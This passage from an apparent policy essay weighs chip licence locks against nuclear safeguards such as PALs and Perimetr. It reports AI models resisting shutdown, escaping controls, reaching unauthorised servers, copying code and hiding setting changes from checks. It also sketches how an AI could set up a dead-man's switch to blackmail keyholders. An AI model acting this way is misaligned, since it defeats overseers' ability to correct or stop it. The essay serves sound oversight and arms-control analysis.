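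Other tests measured how often models interfered with a shutdown while solving a series of problems. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran early trials, and Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later tested 13 models. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* covers a test that the Chinese organisation Fangcun AI ran on a DeepSeek model in October 2026.

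| Model and test | Resisted when only warned of shutdown | Resisted when clearly told to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, early trials | 79% | 7% |
| o3, 13-model study | 88–95% | 2% |
| GPT-5, 13-model study | 88–95% | 0% |
| xAI's Grok 4, 13-model study | 88–95% | 72%, falling to 2% under the strongest wording |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Fangcun AI | 39% | 2.56% |

Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown, and many models rarely resisted to begin with. In Palisade's early trials, the Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind got three leading models to stop resisting completely by explaining how they should comply. Telling the models why they were being shut down also stopped the resistance, even though the reason was that developers would wipe them and replace them with a better model. A system trying to survive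 should have resisted more strongly when given that reason, so these models were probably trying to complete the task.

A test by researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford is harder to explain this way. The Bulgarian news article *ИИ иска право на самозащита* reports that when the researchers told AI agents to shut down another agent, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases. Attempts became more common as the shutdown looked more final. The researchers stressed that this was not evidence of consciousness, and Fangcun AI gave a similar warning about its own results.

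None of this shows that a future system would resist a shutdown with lives at stake. Thorstad points out that the 13-model study involved one task and no serious harm, and that the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came largely from Grok 4. He is right that this is weak evidence for predictions of catastrophe. But even a low rate of resistance matters to someone designing an off-switch, because a rate of 2 per cent would mean 20,000 cases if a million agents faced the same situation.

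Some incidents have happened outside shutdown tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped their intended controls and worked together, according to Axios. In October, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had exploited weaknesses during an evaluation and reached a company server for designing chips, and that another had copied source code out of a protected environment, Inc. Russia reports. Getting into such a server is much less than altering a chip, but it is a concern if chips are to contain the lock.

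A third OpenAI model read that an update might shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, dropped the idea, left notes for a handover and warned the researcher it was working for. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not count this as misalignment, a divergence between a model's goals and its developer's. All three accounts come from OpenAI alone. They describe models exceeding their limits or considering it, but none describes a system successfully resisting a real shutdown.

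### Getting around a licence

Unlike the controls in these tests, which the models could reach, a licence check in the chip's circuits doesn't need the model's cooperation. The chip stops when the allowance runs out, unless the model can get somebody to alter the hardware or steal the signing key.

Keyholders have to know that something is wrong before they will withhold a licence. An AI system that behaves well whenever it is observed will have its licence renewed. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 attacks simulated for the test, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Having five keyholders instead of one adds little protection if they all rely on the same faulty monitoring.

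The system could also do its damage before the licence expires. It can keep running for as long as people take to notice the problem and agree to stop it, plus the time left on the licence. If noticing takes two days, agreeing takes one and the licence then has a day left, the system has four days. Cutting the licence to an hour would save less than a day, so faster detection might help more than a shorter licence.

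Fangcun AI's results suggest that detection will sometimes be difficult. In some trials, the DeepSeek model changed its computer's settings to get around restrictions and then changed them back, so a check at the end might have found nothing wrong.

A system might also leave licensed hardware entirely. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had spread widely across personal computers, even by cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. Licences would probably be most useful in much the same case, because a weak system doesn't require them and they may not be able to stop a very capable one that has already escaped.

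### Millions of chips and copies of models

A government can count and guard every one of its warheads. A few missing warheads would be an international emergency, whereas smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, according to a median estimate cited in Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. The supply is also growing. Barnett and colleagues (2025) cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

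Models are even harder to count. Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 20 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Copying it leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice.

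The reply is that a copied model is useless without hardware to run it on. Fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips as of 2023, according to a count Ansari cites, so governments could require locks at the factory without having to find every chip afterwards. Chips are more like uranium than bombs in this respect, because losing a small amount matters much less than losing enough to build something dangerous.

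This reply is strong for training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of chips, but weaker for running them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, the combined memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. Running it takes some extra memory, so a thief who could never have trained such a model might still run a copy on a few dozen stolen chips. Running thousands of copies at once would take a large supply of chips, so a licence could limit the scale of the harm even if it couldn't prevent every use.

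Training may also get easier to hide. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. A developer can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, which may then have similar abilities but need much less computation.

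Some researchers hope to tie models to particular hardware, so that leaked weights would not run easily anywhere else. Stolen weights would then be more like a single bomb part, which is useless to a thief without the others. Barnett and colleagues rate the idea's technological readiness as low, their category for proposals with no working prototype.

### Mistakes that can be undone

Nobody can call back a missile launched by mistake. Stopping AI chips by mistake usually wastes time and money, but the work can then resume from a saved copy. The order of June 2026, for example, shut down two of Anthropic's models worldwide without destroying them.

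A licensed chip can stop on lost contact alone because it can start again once contact is restored. Perimetr needed other conditions as well, because acting on lost contact alone could have started a war over a broken cable.

Most data centres could accept a mistaken stop every few years, a far higher error rate than is tolerable for nuclear weapons. If engineers held the off-switch to the one-in-a-million standard for nuclear accidents, they would probably have to add so many conditions that it would often fail to stop the chips when it should.

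But some false stops do permanent damage. A patient may die, or a chip's tamper response may blow its fuses. Frequent small stops can also do harm if they lead operators to bypass the control, as missile officers who feared being locked out may have done by setting their code to eight zeros.

Failing to stop a chip can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies if a system escapes or someone releases a dangerous model's weights. The comparison with a PAL therefore partly holds, since wrongly granting permission can be impossible to correct in both cases. Wrongly refusing permission usually does less harm for a chip than for a country under attack, so chip designers have even more reason to err towards refusal.

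### Threats between rivals

To the extent that Perimetr was meant to deter, it depended on an enemy who would fear retaliation, whereas an expiring licence has no enemy to deter. When the licence expires, the chip stops and nothing else happens, even if the person using the chip has never heard of the licence.

A licence can still become a threat if one country controls another's supply. Kellerman compares this with rumours that the United States had put a kill switch in the F-35, a fighter aircraft it sells to its allies. No such switch exists, but the aircraft needs American maintenance, software updates and targeting data, which Washington could withhold. The allies so already depend on something rather like a licence that needs regular renewal.

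The closest analogue to nuclear deterrence in AI policy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to missile strikes on data centres. Rivals would have reason to act because the project would threaten their survival whether it succeeded or got out of control. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position.

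Like Perimetr, MAIM relies on a conditional threat, which deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it. But Perimetr's sensors looked for nuclear explosions, while a state practising MAIM would have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded, probably from intelligence reports and guesses about how fast the project was advancing. A state that waited for certainty might act too late, but acting earlier would risk bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre over a false alarm.

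Hendrycks and colleagues concede that defining thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects are among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them. One of their historical examples is also discouraging. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

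*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes MAIM as an example of arms control for military AI. That description is generous, because MAIM requires no agreement. Shared licences would be closer to arms control, because rivals could stop a project by refusing to sign, without attacking anyone. They would also first have to agree to depend on one another.

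### An AI system with its own Dead Hand

An AI system could in theory copy Perimetr more directly by arranging for harm to follow if anyone switched it off. It might, for instance, leave a program on a computer outside the authorizer's reach that would release stolen secrets if the system stopped sending it signals. The blackmail in the 16-model test came closest to this. The models threatened harm in response to a shutdown, but they had not arranged for anything to happen after they stopped.

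Such an arrangement would be a fail-deadly dead-man's switch aimed at the people holding the off-switch. Each false stop would add to the danger, because a simple version could not distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a network failure. Preventing accidental triggering would require extra conditions, like those Perimetr's designers added. Secrecy would also create the same problem it did for Perimetr, since a hidden threat deters nobody. Announcing the threat might deter the keyholders, but it would also help them look for the program.

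An operating licence makes the keyholders harder to blackmail, though it can't remove the program, which could run on any cheap computer. In the test, one executive could call off the shutdown. If three of five keyholders have to sign each renewal, a system that frightens one or two of them still needs at least one more signature. And if the keyholders are too frightened or divided to decide, the licence runs out and the chips stop. With a kill signal, the same indecision would leave the system running and give it more time to prepare further threats.

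### Stolen chips and nuclear inspectors

Most of these differences matter less for stolen or diverted chips. A thief has no right to uninterrupted service, hospitals are unlikely to depend on smuggled hardware, and the opponent is a person or a state, as it was for PAL designers. A licence that expires would stop the chip without anyone having to find it.

A few chips with failed locks would matter little, but enough chips are smuggled for widespread failures to be serious. Smuggled chips provided about 10 per cent of China's AI training capacity, according to the same estimate that put the number smuggled into the country in 2024 at 140,000. Higher estimates put the share at 40 per cent. The lock would still have to withstand tampering in laboratories that a government might make available to the smugglers' customers.

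PALs do not help anyone find out which chips exist or whether their locks still work. Arms-control inspectors have long experience with similar questions. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each type of agreement. However, there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

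Under the original, weaker rules, inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, which persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. AI inspectors who checked only registered data centres would make the same mistake. Baker suggests combining inspections with tips from intelligence agencies, as nuclear inspectors do.

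He also found that every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI chips that governments can quickly extend, and researching ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. With that preparation, he expects the problems to be no worse than the ones nuclear inspectors managed. He estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, if the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres.

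Nuclear inspectors can often settle a dispute with a physical measurement. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe this case, argue that nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI system will do harm. Counting chips and checking their locks is much closer to what nuclear inspectors do, so a treaty about hardware should be easier to verify than one about how models behave.

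Even good verification lasts only as long as governments want it to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The locks in American weapons kept working because they had never depended on the treaty. But chips that needed signatures from several governments might all stop if those governments stopped cooperating, or one country might take over the signing. A treaty governing such chips would therefore have to specify who could renew their licences after it ended.
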